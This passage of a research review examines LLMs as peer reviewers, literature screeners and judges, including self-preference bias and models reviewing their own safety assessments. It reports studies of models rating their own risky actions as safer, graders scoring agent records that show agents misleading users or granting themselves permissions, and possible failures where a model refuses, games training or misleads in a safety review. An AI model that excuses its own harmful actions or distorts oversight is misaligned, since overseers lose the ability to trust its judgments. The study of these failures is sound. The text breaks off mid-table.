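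Leysen and colleagues argue that lowering a rating solely because of a paper's statement of AI use is a bias, since the reviewer has checked nothing new. That seems too strong for the most extreme statement, the only one in which no author took responsibility for the content. A reviewer who can't rerun the experiments has some reason to worry about that, though none of the 160 real statements the team read went so far. Lower ratings for the agent statement are more troubling, because it said that the authors had reviewed every step. Such ratings give authors who expect an AI reviewer a reason to play down what the agent did.

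### Generous ratings and borderline papers

Older studies found that LLMs were too generous, especially to weak papers. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Its average rating was 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, it gave 479 a score that the study counted as acceptable. But the study's cutoff for acceptable was 5, which means slightly below the acceptance threshold on ICLR's scale, so this result exaggerates the model's generosity.

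The ratings also depended heavily on the instructions. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini example papers for each score and asked it to be critical, half of its ratings were 8s, compared with only 7% when they asked it to be a tough evaluator.

Some newer models no longer give generous ratings. In the table above, the ratings from Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash differed by more than four points on the same papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that ratings from OpenAI and Claude models were fairly close to human ones for rejected papers and ordinary accepted papers, but lower than human ones for papers chosen for talks. All the models tested used a narrower part of the scale than people did.

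Other models still praise too freely. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of ICLR papers for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "suitable for publication". These phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

A narrow range of ratings is harder to correct than uniformly high ones, because it makes good and bad papers harder to tell apart. If a model added one point to every paper, a conference could raise its threshold to compensate. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI ratings of 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026. The human ratings put a random accepted paper ahead of a random rejected one about 82% of the time, and the AI ratings did so about 71% of the time. This may exaggerate how uninformative the AI ratings were, since ICLR had told area chairs which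 reviews its detectors flagged, and the chairs may have ignored some of those reviews.

A generous review matters most for a borderline paper. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied this at ICLR 2024, where they classified 15.8% of reviews as AI-assisted. These reviews gave ratings 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. When the two ratings differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

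They then matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. For example, a paper with human ratings of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted rating of 8 could be matched with one that had human ratings of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

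The LLM may not have caused the higher ratings. Reviewers who use an LLM may be more generous, or may know less about the subject and hesitate to reject a paper. Matching similar papers can't control for differences between reviewers.

In an experiment at ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers either to a ban on LLMs or to a rule that allowed limited help from them. The choice of rule had almost no effect on ratings, confidence or decisions, although reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when LLMs were allowed.

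The two results may be compatible. More than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under the ban had used an LLM anyway, which makes the two groups more alike. If everyone in the other group used one, and using one adds 0.14 points on ICLR's ten-point scale, the groups would differ by only about 0.11 points, or roughly 0.06 on ICML's six-point scale, which is easy to miss. The other group's rule also allowed only polishing and explanation, so we can learn little from the experiment about reviewers who let the model decide.

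Area chairs also use LLMs. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial LLM use in 49% of meta-reviews at ICLR 2025. Among papers with similar ratings, those with an LLM-assisted meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. For a paper that otherwise had a 50% chance of acceptance, that would correspond to a 55% chance.

Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to write the meta-reviews. It recommended accepting 44 papers, while the conference had accepted 107, so the model itself was probably not the source of the leniency. As one explanation, they suggest that area chairs use an LLM to summarise the reviews when they accept a paper, but write rejections themselves because these need more careful reasons.

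### Famous universities

Some LLMs also favour authors from prestigious institutions when given their names and affiliations. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models the same papers with different authors and affiliations. Most ratings did not change, but those that did usually favoured the higher-ranked university. GPT-4o mini rated accepted ICLR papers higher with the higher-ranked university in 15.3% of comparisons and lower in 6.2%.

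The bias was stronger in the probabilities that the models assigned to each rating than in their final ratings. For one small model, Ministral 8B, the higher-ranked university won 68.6% of comparisons by probability but only 4.3% by final rating. A conference that ranked papers by these probabilities would therefore be more affected by the bias than one that used whole-number ratings, which mostly hide it.

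*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini gave papers in the physical, biological and social sciences lower scores for quality if they came from less prestigious universities. The effects on rejection were smaller and mostly uncertain. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no such bias in two other models.

Double-blind review may not be enough to prevent this. Before their main experiment, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could tell who had written 6 of the 10 papers they were using without seeing the names, because earlier versions or news coverage had appeared in its training data. They had to change the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers.

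## Can language models decide which studies enter a literature review?

In medicine, the best LLM system tested so far found more of the relevant studies than trained people did. In software engineering, which is much closer to AI research, LLMs missed about half of the relevant papers.

Deciding what enters a literature review is a different job from peer review. A systematic review tries to find and combine all the evidence on a question, usually in four steps:

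1. Search. The reviewers run keyword searches in several databases and delete duplicates.
2. Title and abstract screening. They compare each record with written criteria and discard the irrelevant ones.
3. Full-text screening. They read the remaining papers and apply the criteria again.
4. Data extraction. They copy out the results and other details that they need to combine the studies.

The second step is slow. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that people spend about 89 seconds on each record. At that speed, one person would need almost 250 hours to screen 10,000 records, and ideally two people screen each one independently. According to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, accepts a single screener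 for abstracts but considers two essential for the final decision on full texts.

### Measuring a screener

Three measures describe how well a person or a model screens. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records that the screener keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that the screener discards. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant. If TP and FP are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant records kept, and FN and TN the numbers of relevant and irrelevant records discarded, then:

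- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant, and an LLM screens them with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Discarded | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The precision is 190/1,170, or about 16%. This is acceptable because people will read the 1,170 papers in the next step and can throw out the 980 irrelevant ones. The 10 missed papers matter more, because normally nobody looks at them again. Overall accuracy is almost useless here, since a model that discarded every record would be right 98% of the time.

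### The medical evidence

The best result comes from otto-SR, a system built on OpenAI's models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for the researchers. At these rates, out of 200 relevant studies, otto-SR would miss about 7 and the researchers about 37.

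The test treated the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening as correct, but those decisions are open to dispute. When the researchers used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had found 64. Two people checked every discrepancy. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, but if the original reviewers also missed some, a few of otto-SR's "errors" in the first test may have been correct decisions. With the updated set of studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significance.

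otto-SR's developers ran this test themselves, and UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* says that they had not released the tool publicly as of 2026. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether it does as well on other reviews.

In a smaller study, *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, human reviewers disagreed on 22 of 160 abstracts, and another researcher settled each disagreement. The AI platform being tested kept 107 of the 119 abstracts that people included in their final decisions, a sensitivity of 90%, but discarded only 24 of the 41 that they excluded. Six of its 29 errors were on abstracts that the human reviewers had disagreed about.

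A model's measured sensitivity also depends on which human decisions it is compared with. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. GPT-4o kept every study that people included after reading the full text, but only 58% to 100% of the records they had kept at the abstract stage, depending on the batch. People often keep a doubtful abstract so that they can check the full paper, so a model that discards it may not remove anything that belongs in the review. Sensitivity to the studies in the final review is therefore the more useful measure.

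Results from medical studies are mixed. *HUMAN, AI, OR BOTH?* (2026) found that two AI-assisted methods were less sensitive than a pair of human screeners, so people had to rescreen the excluded records. Rescreening used up some of the time that the AI had saved.

### Does this transfer to AI research?

Huotala and colleagues tested nine LLMs on 34,528 records from 24 software-engineering reviews. The reviews had included 4,197 of these records. GPT-4o missed the fewest relevant records, at 34%, while DeepSeek R1 missed 58%. Averaged across the reviews, the models missed 49%.

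The share of relevant papers missed depended more on the review's topic than on the model. Across all nine models, it ranged from 18% in the easiest review to 85% in the hardest. Excellent results on one review are therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on another.

Newer models were only slightly better at screening. Huotala and colleagues tested seven older LLMs and eight newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of 1,726 records. The average Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, was 0.347 for the older models and 0.365 for the newer ones. A score of 1 means perfect screening, and 0 is no better than guessing. Most of the newer models ran with little reasoning time, although the team had earlier found that more reasoning made almost no difference.

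The set-up may explain part of the gap between these results and otto-SR's. otto-SR is a purpose-built system, whereas Huotala and colleagues used general models with a standard prompt. Some reviews also had criteria that nobody could apply from an abstract, such as the year or place of publication. But when the team removed such criteria from seven difficult reviews and spelled out abbreviations in the rest, sensitivity improved only slightly.

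The human decisions may also explain some of the disagreement. For two of the 24 reviews, the dataset contained only papers that the reviewers had included. The models kept 79% of one set but 26% of the other. Perhaps the second team's written criteria did not fully describe how it chose its papers.

Adding a second model may not help much. The models agreed strongly with each other (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Huotala and colleagues point out that this could mean the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes seem likely, given how many papers the models missed.

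AI research probably resembles software engineering more than medicine. The abstract of a medical trial usually names the treatment and the patients. A paper about a model that hides its mistakes might call this deception, scheming or a failure of oversight, and the preferred term may change within a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review of AI tools for hospitals, provides a little direct evidence. In a human-labelled sample, two Llama models found 67.5% and 80% of the relevant papers. According to the review, neither was good enough to exclude papers without human help.

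### AI safety reviews that used an LLM

At least two reviews of AI safety research have used an LLM for the first screening. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) had GPT-4-turbo screen 3,087 records by title and abstract. The model had to judge whether each paper concerned "the safety or integrity of LLMs", which the prompt defined as the generation, detection, classification, moderation or jailbreaking of harmful content. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. GPT-4-turbo had to include any paper it was unsure about.

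By this definition, the imaginary study of whether Larch hides its mistakes would not count as safety research, although it would fit Silva's definition well. An LLM could follow the prompt perfectly and still leave out most research on deceptive models. That may be fine for a survey of harmful content, but a reader who knows only that an LLM selected papers on "LLM safety" could easily misunderstand what the survey covers.

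Four of the survey's authors made the final decision on the records that GPT-4-turbo had kept. This procedure catches irrelevant papers, but it can't reveal how many relevant ones the model discarded.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 242 papers along with its research questions and criteria, and Claude selected 70. The authors checked the other 172, found nothing useful, and kept 50 of the 70 for the final review. If their judgement was right, Claude missed no useful papers and had a precision of 71%.

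The review started with about 1,300 papers, and a simple program removed more than 1,000 of them by date and keyword before Claude saw any. The check on Claude's exclusions didn't cover those papers, so we don't know whether the program removed relevant ones that used unexpected words.

Many system cards, preprints and forum posts on safety may not reach the screening step. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in LLM evaluation and safety, separately handled "grey literature", meaning reports published outside journals and conferences, and kept 11 of 24 such records alongside 373 ordinary studies. *AI Safety for Everyone* tried to find important work outside peer review by following citations from 11 influential papers. Following citations can find a preprint that the database search missed, but probably not one that other researchers have ignored.

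### Famous papers and old papers

A researcher who asks an LLM to suggest papers, instead of searching a database, will often get famous ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked the references that several models produced and looked up those that existed. Depending on the model, the median reference had 359 to 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. Papers that are free to read made up at least 90% of the references from two GPT-5 models, but only 50% to 55% of published research.

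People also cite famous papers more often than obscure ones, so it would be fairer to compare LLMs' choices with human reference lists. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which LLMs amplified this habit, favouring much-cited papers and prestigious venues. But *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found no strong preference for much-cited papers.

Studies also disagree about whether LLMs prefer recent papers. Algaba and colleagues and *Who Gets Recommended?* found that they do, while *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that they prefer older ones. In most of the models it tested, the age gap between the papers cited by the model and those cited by people was largest for citations that contrast one finding with another. For those citations, GPT-5.1's papers were on average 2.8 years older than people's. The studies gave the models different tasks, which may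 explain the disagreement. A bias towards older papers would be particularly harmful in AI research, where the best evidence against a claim may be only a few months old.

A tool that searches a current database avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on a model's memory of the papers. But under guidance that Cochrane republished in 2026, AI search agents such as Undermind and Elicit are acceptable for a first look at a subject but not for the formal search.

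### What evidence-synthesis organisations require

Cochrane and three similar organisations (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) adopted a joint position on AI in 2025. It allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity (Flemyng et al., 2025). People must oversee its use, and the authors remain responsible for the result.

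Authors must also report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including decisions about which studies are eligible. They should give:

- the tool's name and version, and the date they used it
- what they used it for
- evidence that it works well enough for this review
- any financial or other interest they have in the tool
- its limitations and possible biases

They generally don't have to report help with spelling or grammar.

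The statement also suggests a safer role for AI, as a second screener in rapid reviews. In these reviews, one person often screens all the abstracts, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. If a record stays in whenever either the person or the tool selects it, adding the tool can only reduce the number of missed studies, though reviewers will have more full texts to read.

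The four organisations base their position on recommendations called Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). Thomas and Hair, two of the researchers involved, write in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that any use of AI for screening must be validated within the review itself, even if the AI did well on someone else's review. The results from software engineering support this rule, since the same models did well on some reviews and very badly on others.

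Thomas and Hair say that researchers have not agreed on how good a tool has to be. Cochrane has to choose a standard for CESAR, a trial it is running that randomly assigns two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, to tasks in 10 to 15 review updates and compares them with people working without AI. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner says that a tool is dropped from the trial if its estimated sensitivity is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval is below 95%.

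The human researchers in the otto-SR test had a sensitivity of 81.7%, so they would have narrowly passed the first rule and would probably have failed the second. All nine LLMs in the full software-engineering test would have failed the first rule.

Gartlehner, who also works at RTI International, discloses that RTI invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Cochrane expected results in the second half of 2026, but none appear to be public as of early December.

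### Checking the discarded records

*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes that several people first screen 10% to 20% of the records and use their decisions to test the models. If the models do badly, the review team can stop. Otherwise, three LLMs screen the remaining records. Their decision stands when all three agree, and a person decides the rest.

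In the example with 10,000 records, a first batch of 1,000 (a 10% sample) would contain only about 20 relevant records. Even if the model kept all 20, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%, because a model with 86% sensitivity would keep all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The batch can therefore reveal a bad model but is too small to prove that a model reaches 95% sensitivity.

A team can also check a random sample of the records that the model discarded. Suppose people read 300 of the 8,830 discarded records and find nothing relevant. If a share p of all the discarded records is relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the model missed no more than about 88 relevant papers. If a sample of n records contains no relevant papers, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

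The model found 190 relevant papers. If it missed 88, the most that limit allows, its sensitivity would be only 68%. To be confident that it missed no more than 10, the team would have to check over 2,000 discarded records and find no relevant papers.

*Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia* shows the problem in a real review. Claude proposed discarding 663 of 687 records. The reviewers rescreened a random sample of 66 of the 663 and agreed with Claude every time. By the same calculation, up to 4.4% of the discarded records, or about 29, could still be relevant, which is more than the 24 Claude proposed keeping. The true number is probably much lower, but a sample of 66 is too small to establish this.

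Larger samples help. The *Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* has one person check 10% of the records that an LLM labels irrelevant, up to 500, and the same share of those it labels relevant. If 500 checks found no misses, the limit in our example would fall to about 53 papers. If they found one relevant paper, the best estimate would be about 18 missed papers (8,830/500), and the team would have good reason to change the prompt and screen again.

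All these calculations assume that the people checking the sample recognise relevant papers. They also cover only the records the search returned. If nobody searched the Alignment Forum or the AI companies' websites, a sample of the discarded records can't show how many relevant posts and system cards are missing.

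## Do models judge their own work more leniently?

Some do, but the effect is usually small when a model judges a finished text. It can be much larger when a model judges something it has just done in the same conversation.

A model shows self-preference when it favors its own output, or that of its model family, over equally good work by others. This is narrower than a general preference for LLM-polished prose, which can favor any model's output.

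### Measuring self-preference

Suppose a model rates its own summary of an article and another model's summary, and human experts rate the same two summaries.

| | Its own summary | The other summary |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating | 8 | 6 |
| Experts' rating | 7 | 5 |

The model rates its own summary 8 and the other summary 6, while the experts rate them 7 and 5. Both prefer the model's summary by two points, and the model is one point more generous than the experts to each. Self-preference can be measured as the model's rating minus the reference rating for its own output, minus the same difference for the other output. Here that gives (8 − 7) − (6 − 5) = 0. If the experts had given the model's own summary a 5, it would be (8 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 2.

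Raw ratings can also hide a bias. If a model gives both its own summary and another one a 7, but experts give its own a 5 and the other a 7, the model has favoured itself by two points.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an influential early study using summaries of news articles, found that a model's self-preference correlated with its ability to recognise its own summaries. But the study measured self-preference by comparing a model's ratings of its own summaries with its ratings of other summaries. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues point out in *Play Favorites* (2025) that a model would look biased by this measure if its summaries really were better.

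Subtracting a reference rating helps, but the result can still show leniency where there is none if the model uses a narrow part of the scale. Suppose a model gives an 8 to any summary the experts rate 9 and a 6 to any they rate 5, whoever wrote it. If the experts rate its own summary 5 and the other summary 9, the formula gives (6 − 5) − (8 − 9) = 2, although the model applied the same rule to both.

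Spiliopoulou and colleagues deal with this by fitting a regression. In simplified form, it is

judge's rating = a + b × (human rating) + c × (own output) + d × (same family).

"Own output" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and "same family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. Each judge has its own a, which allows for general generosity, and its own b, which allows for a narrow range of ratings. The judge's self-preference, c, is how much higher it rates its own text than an unrelated model's text with the same human rating. For example, if a = 0, b = 0.8 and c = 0.25, and people rate a text 0.5, the judge rates it 0.4 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

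In one study, nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers on criteria such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people also scored each answer. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more harshly than those of other models. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

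The self-preference was only about 0.02, but most average ratings were between 0.90 and 1.0, so even a difference that small could change which of two good models ranks higher.

These estimates depend on the human scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were strong models, and if their answers were better in ways the raters missed, the difference would show up as bias in the regression. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with ratings from a separate model family instead of the human scores. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that the estimates reflect quality the raters missed.

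*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for LLM judges, measures how much more a judge prefers text from its own model family than people do, then subtracts the excess preference that six control judges show for the same text. If every judge overrates a certain model's text, perhaps because it is fluent, this measure doesn't count that as self-preference.

### Why a model might favour its own output

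A model might judge its own work more leniently because it recognises the text, finds the wording familiar, or repeats the mistake it made when writing. It might also respond to a label that names it as the author.

Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity, which is low when the model can easily predict the words. LLM judges tend to rate low-perplexity text higher, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether this explains self-preference by comparing texts with similar perplexity. It used a ratio that is above 1 when a judge gives undeserved credit to its own output more often than to other models' output.

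For the most predictable quarter of texts, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 1.03 on HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. So familiarity can't fully explain the bias on code, but hardly any bias remained on the health answers once the study accounted for familiarity.

The same study asked each judge whether it had written each text. Self-preference was stronger for texts the judge recognised as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on LiveCodeBench. This fits the recognition theory, but the causation could run the other way if judges tend to guess that good-looking code is their own. The code a judge "recognises" would then also be the code it overrates.

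Changing only the author label avoids this problem. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judge's own or another model's can bias ratings in both directions. But a label test measures only the effect of the stated author. A judge unaffected by labels could still overrate its own text because it is prone to the same mistakes it made when writing.

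If a model gets a hard physics question wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one, it may choose its own because it doesn't understand the question. It might have chosen anyone else's wrong answer for the same reason.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favor their own work in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent, and asked the judge again. They counted as self-preference only how much more the judge favored its own bad answer than it favored the replacement.

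The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The first two result columns give the average probability that the judge chose the worse answer.

| Size of judge | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
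| 1.5 | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose the worse answer about half the time, whether or not it had written that answer, so it was probably guessing. The largest judge chose the worse answer much less often, but about twice as often when that answer was its own. In this family, the better judges had more self-preference.

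The model may still be favouring answers because they fit its preferences, rather than because they are its own. AlpacaEval has no objectively correct answers, so a majority vote of three other LLMs decided which answer was worse. A Qwen model whose preferences differ from theirs would write answers that fit its own preferences and then choose those answers when judging.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to experiments from four earlier papers, including the one by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer with a probability of 33.5%, but it was 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose another model's wrong answer. Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers by 6.5 points. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that letting the judge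 reason step by step reduces the bias, despite earlier claims that it does.

If the goal is to find errors, a judge that shares the author's mistakes is as harmful as one that favours its own work, because both let errors through. The two problems need different remedies, though. Hiding the author's name removes the effect of the label, but it won't stop a judge that doesn't understand a physics question from accepting a wrong answer.

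### Judging something the model has just done

So far the judge has read finished texts, but an AI agent often has to judge its own actions, for example when it checks its own code before submitting it.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* tested whether models rate an action differently when they think they just took it than when they think another model did. The study covered 10 leading LLMs and 4,500 samples, including ethical dilemmas, factual questions and tasks on a computer. Models consistently rated the risk lower when the action seemed to be theirs, which the study calls self-attribution bias. In one test, researchers forced models to click a phishing link, which is designed to steal information. The models then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

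Follow-up experiments show that leniency depends heavily on how the model learns that the action is its own. Stating "you wrote this" had little effect on the ratings. Ratings became much more lenient when the action was placed in the model's own previous turn of the conversation, as if the model had just produced it. When the researchers removed all such cues, models judged their own code about as strictly as other models' code. In this setting, recognizing their own work or finding its wording familiar seems to have had little effect by itself.

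The researchers also checked whether leniency made the models worse at telling correct code from incorrect code. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct piece of code above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

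The judge's AUROC was 0.99 on code from a fixed collection, presented as if the judge had written it, but 0.89 on code it had actually just written. The share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1% to 11%. A developer who tested the judge only on the fixed collection would greatly overestimate its reliability.

Uniform leniency wouldn't produce this fall. If a judge added one point to every rating, the order would stay the same and so would the AUROC. The judge must have had more trouble separating good code from bad in its own work. It may have been especially lenient towards incorrect code, or the misunderstanding that caused a bug may also have kept it from noticing the bug.

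In the computer tasks, models sometimes rated the risk of their own action 0 out of 10 when they had rated the same action 9 or 10 without the cues. This was rare, but it happened 5 to 10 times as often as the reverse. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so we don't know how large the effect would be in long ones, or when a model does something seriously harmful without anyone forcing it to.

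A reviewer could easily create similar conditions by asking an LLM to draft a review and then asking, in the same chat, whether the review's criticisms are fair. The model would again be judging its own previous turn, although none of these experiments tested reviews of papers. Opening a new conversation for the second question should avoid most of the problem.

### Tests that found little or no bias

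Anthropic often uses Claude models to grade the behaviour of other Claude models, so it has a practical reason to look for self-preference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which graders read records of an AI agent at work and scored how safely it had behaved. Some records contained unacceptable behaviour, such as the agent misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. Each grader saw the same records with two labels, one attributing them to Claude and the other to another company's leading model.

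Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was measurably more lenient when the record was attributed to Claude, especially if the instructions included a reminder that the model was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a noticeable bias in three of the four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had a bias of less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

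The bias has not disappeared as models have improved. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Claude Opus 4.7 also tended to favour records labelled as Claude's. Mythos 5.1 was the first model after Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, though it was only 0.1 points.

An average increase of 0.1 points could mean that every score rose slightly or that one score in 100 jumped from 0 to 10, which would be much more worrying. The rare reversals in the self-attribution experiments are a reason to look at individual scores as well as the average.

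These results don't conflict with the larger effects in the previous section's kind of experiment, where the action sat in the model's own conversation.

Anthropic changed only the stated author, and stating the author had little effect in the self-attribution experiments either. For the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic also took the records from a model that was not among the graders, so that no grader could recognise its own work. The test therefore provides little evidence about leniency caused by familiar wording or shared mistakes. Elsewhere in the same system card, Opus 4.6 graded how well Mythos Preview follows the company's written principles, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model that reasons like its grader may get good scores for that reason alone.

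Zubeldia and colleagues checked for a similar bias in their error-detection study, which used three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Eight of the reviewing systems used models from only one of these companies, so each of the eight had one judge from the same company and two from the others.

For each system, the researchers took the detection rate given by the judge from its own family and subtracted the average of the rates given by the other two judges. If the OpenAI judge credited a GPT-5.5 reviewer with 62% of the errors and the others credited it with 60% and 61%, the difference would be 1.5 percentage points. Self-preference should make these differences positive. They averaged −1.37 points for astrophysics papers and −0.17 for machine-learning papers, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting for some judges being more generous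 to every system barely changed the results.

Zubeldia and colleagues also looked at votes that split two to one. If family made no difference, the dissenting judge would come from the reviewer's own family a third of the time. Self-preference would raise that share in cases where the dissenter was the only judge who thought the review had found the error. The share in those cases was lower, at 16.9% in astrophysics and 24.3% in machine learning.

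This is good evidence that self-preference did not inflate the detection rates, but the task gave the judges little opportunity to show such a preference. They had a description of each planted error and only had to check whether the review mentioned it. The researchers did not run the family test on the votes about false alarms, which are closer to what an area chair has to decide. The test also could not detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for a certain style of review.

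### A paper about the judge

Suppose a university team writes a paper about whether Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, hides its mistakes, and a reviewer gives the paper to Larch. Larch did not write the paper, so it could recognise its own text only in any transcripts the paper quotes, and no label names it as the author. Larch could pass every test described above and still be biased about this paper because the paper is about Larch.

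The bias could also go in either direction. A model that favours its own text overrates it, but a model that favours itself as a subject would overrate papers that make it look safe and underrate papers that make it look dangerous. If Larch added a point to each paper that made it look safe and took a point from each that made it look dangerous, its average error would be zero when there were equal numbers of both. Researchers measuring self-preference would then miss the bias unless they separated the papers by their conclusions.

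Researchers could test for this by replacing Larch's name with another model's throughout a paper and comparing the two ratings, once for a favourable paper and once for a critical one. This would be like Anthropic's label test, but would change the paper's subject instead of its author. None of the experiments above did this. The swap would detect only a bias that depends on the name. If Larch can't identify why a test for hidden mistakes is too easy, it will miss the problem whichever model the paper names.

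## What can go wrong when a model reviews research on its own safety?

A model that reviews research on its own safety, or on the safety of a closely related model, can overlook what the researchers overlooked, judge too leniently, refuse the work or do only part of it, or deliberately mislead. Researchers have seen versions of the first three failures, mostly outside real reviews. Nobody appears to have caught a model deliberately distorting a review of safety research.

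Direct experiments are scarce. The clearest real examples are in Anthropic's system cards, where one Claude model reviews the alignment assessment of another.

### Claude's review of Claude

The card for Claude Opus 4.7, published in April 2026, has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Anthropic gave a late draft of the alignment assessment to Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had decided not to release generally. Mythos Preview could also read staff discussions on Slack.

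*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on the card, quotes the review. Mythos Preview called the assessment "a fair summary" but noted that it "was assembled under real time pressure". The researchers had not fully explained their results on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They also had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. According to Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, Anthropic replied that it broadly agreed.

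At least five later cards have the same section, including Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the main gaps the reviewer named in the Opus 4.7 card and four of the later ones.

| Model assessed (2026) | Reviewer | Gaps the reviewer named | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (April) | Mythos Preview | Time pressure, unexplained results, less evidence from internal use | Broadly agreed |
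| Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos Preview | No specific test for "training-gaming", meaning behaviour aimed at the scoring in training | Agreed that it should measure this better |
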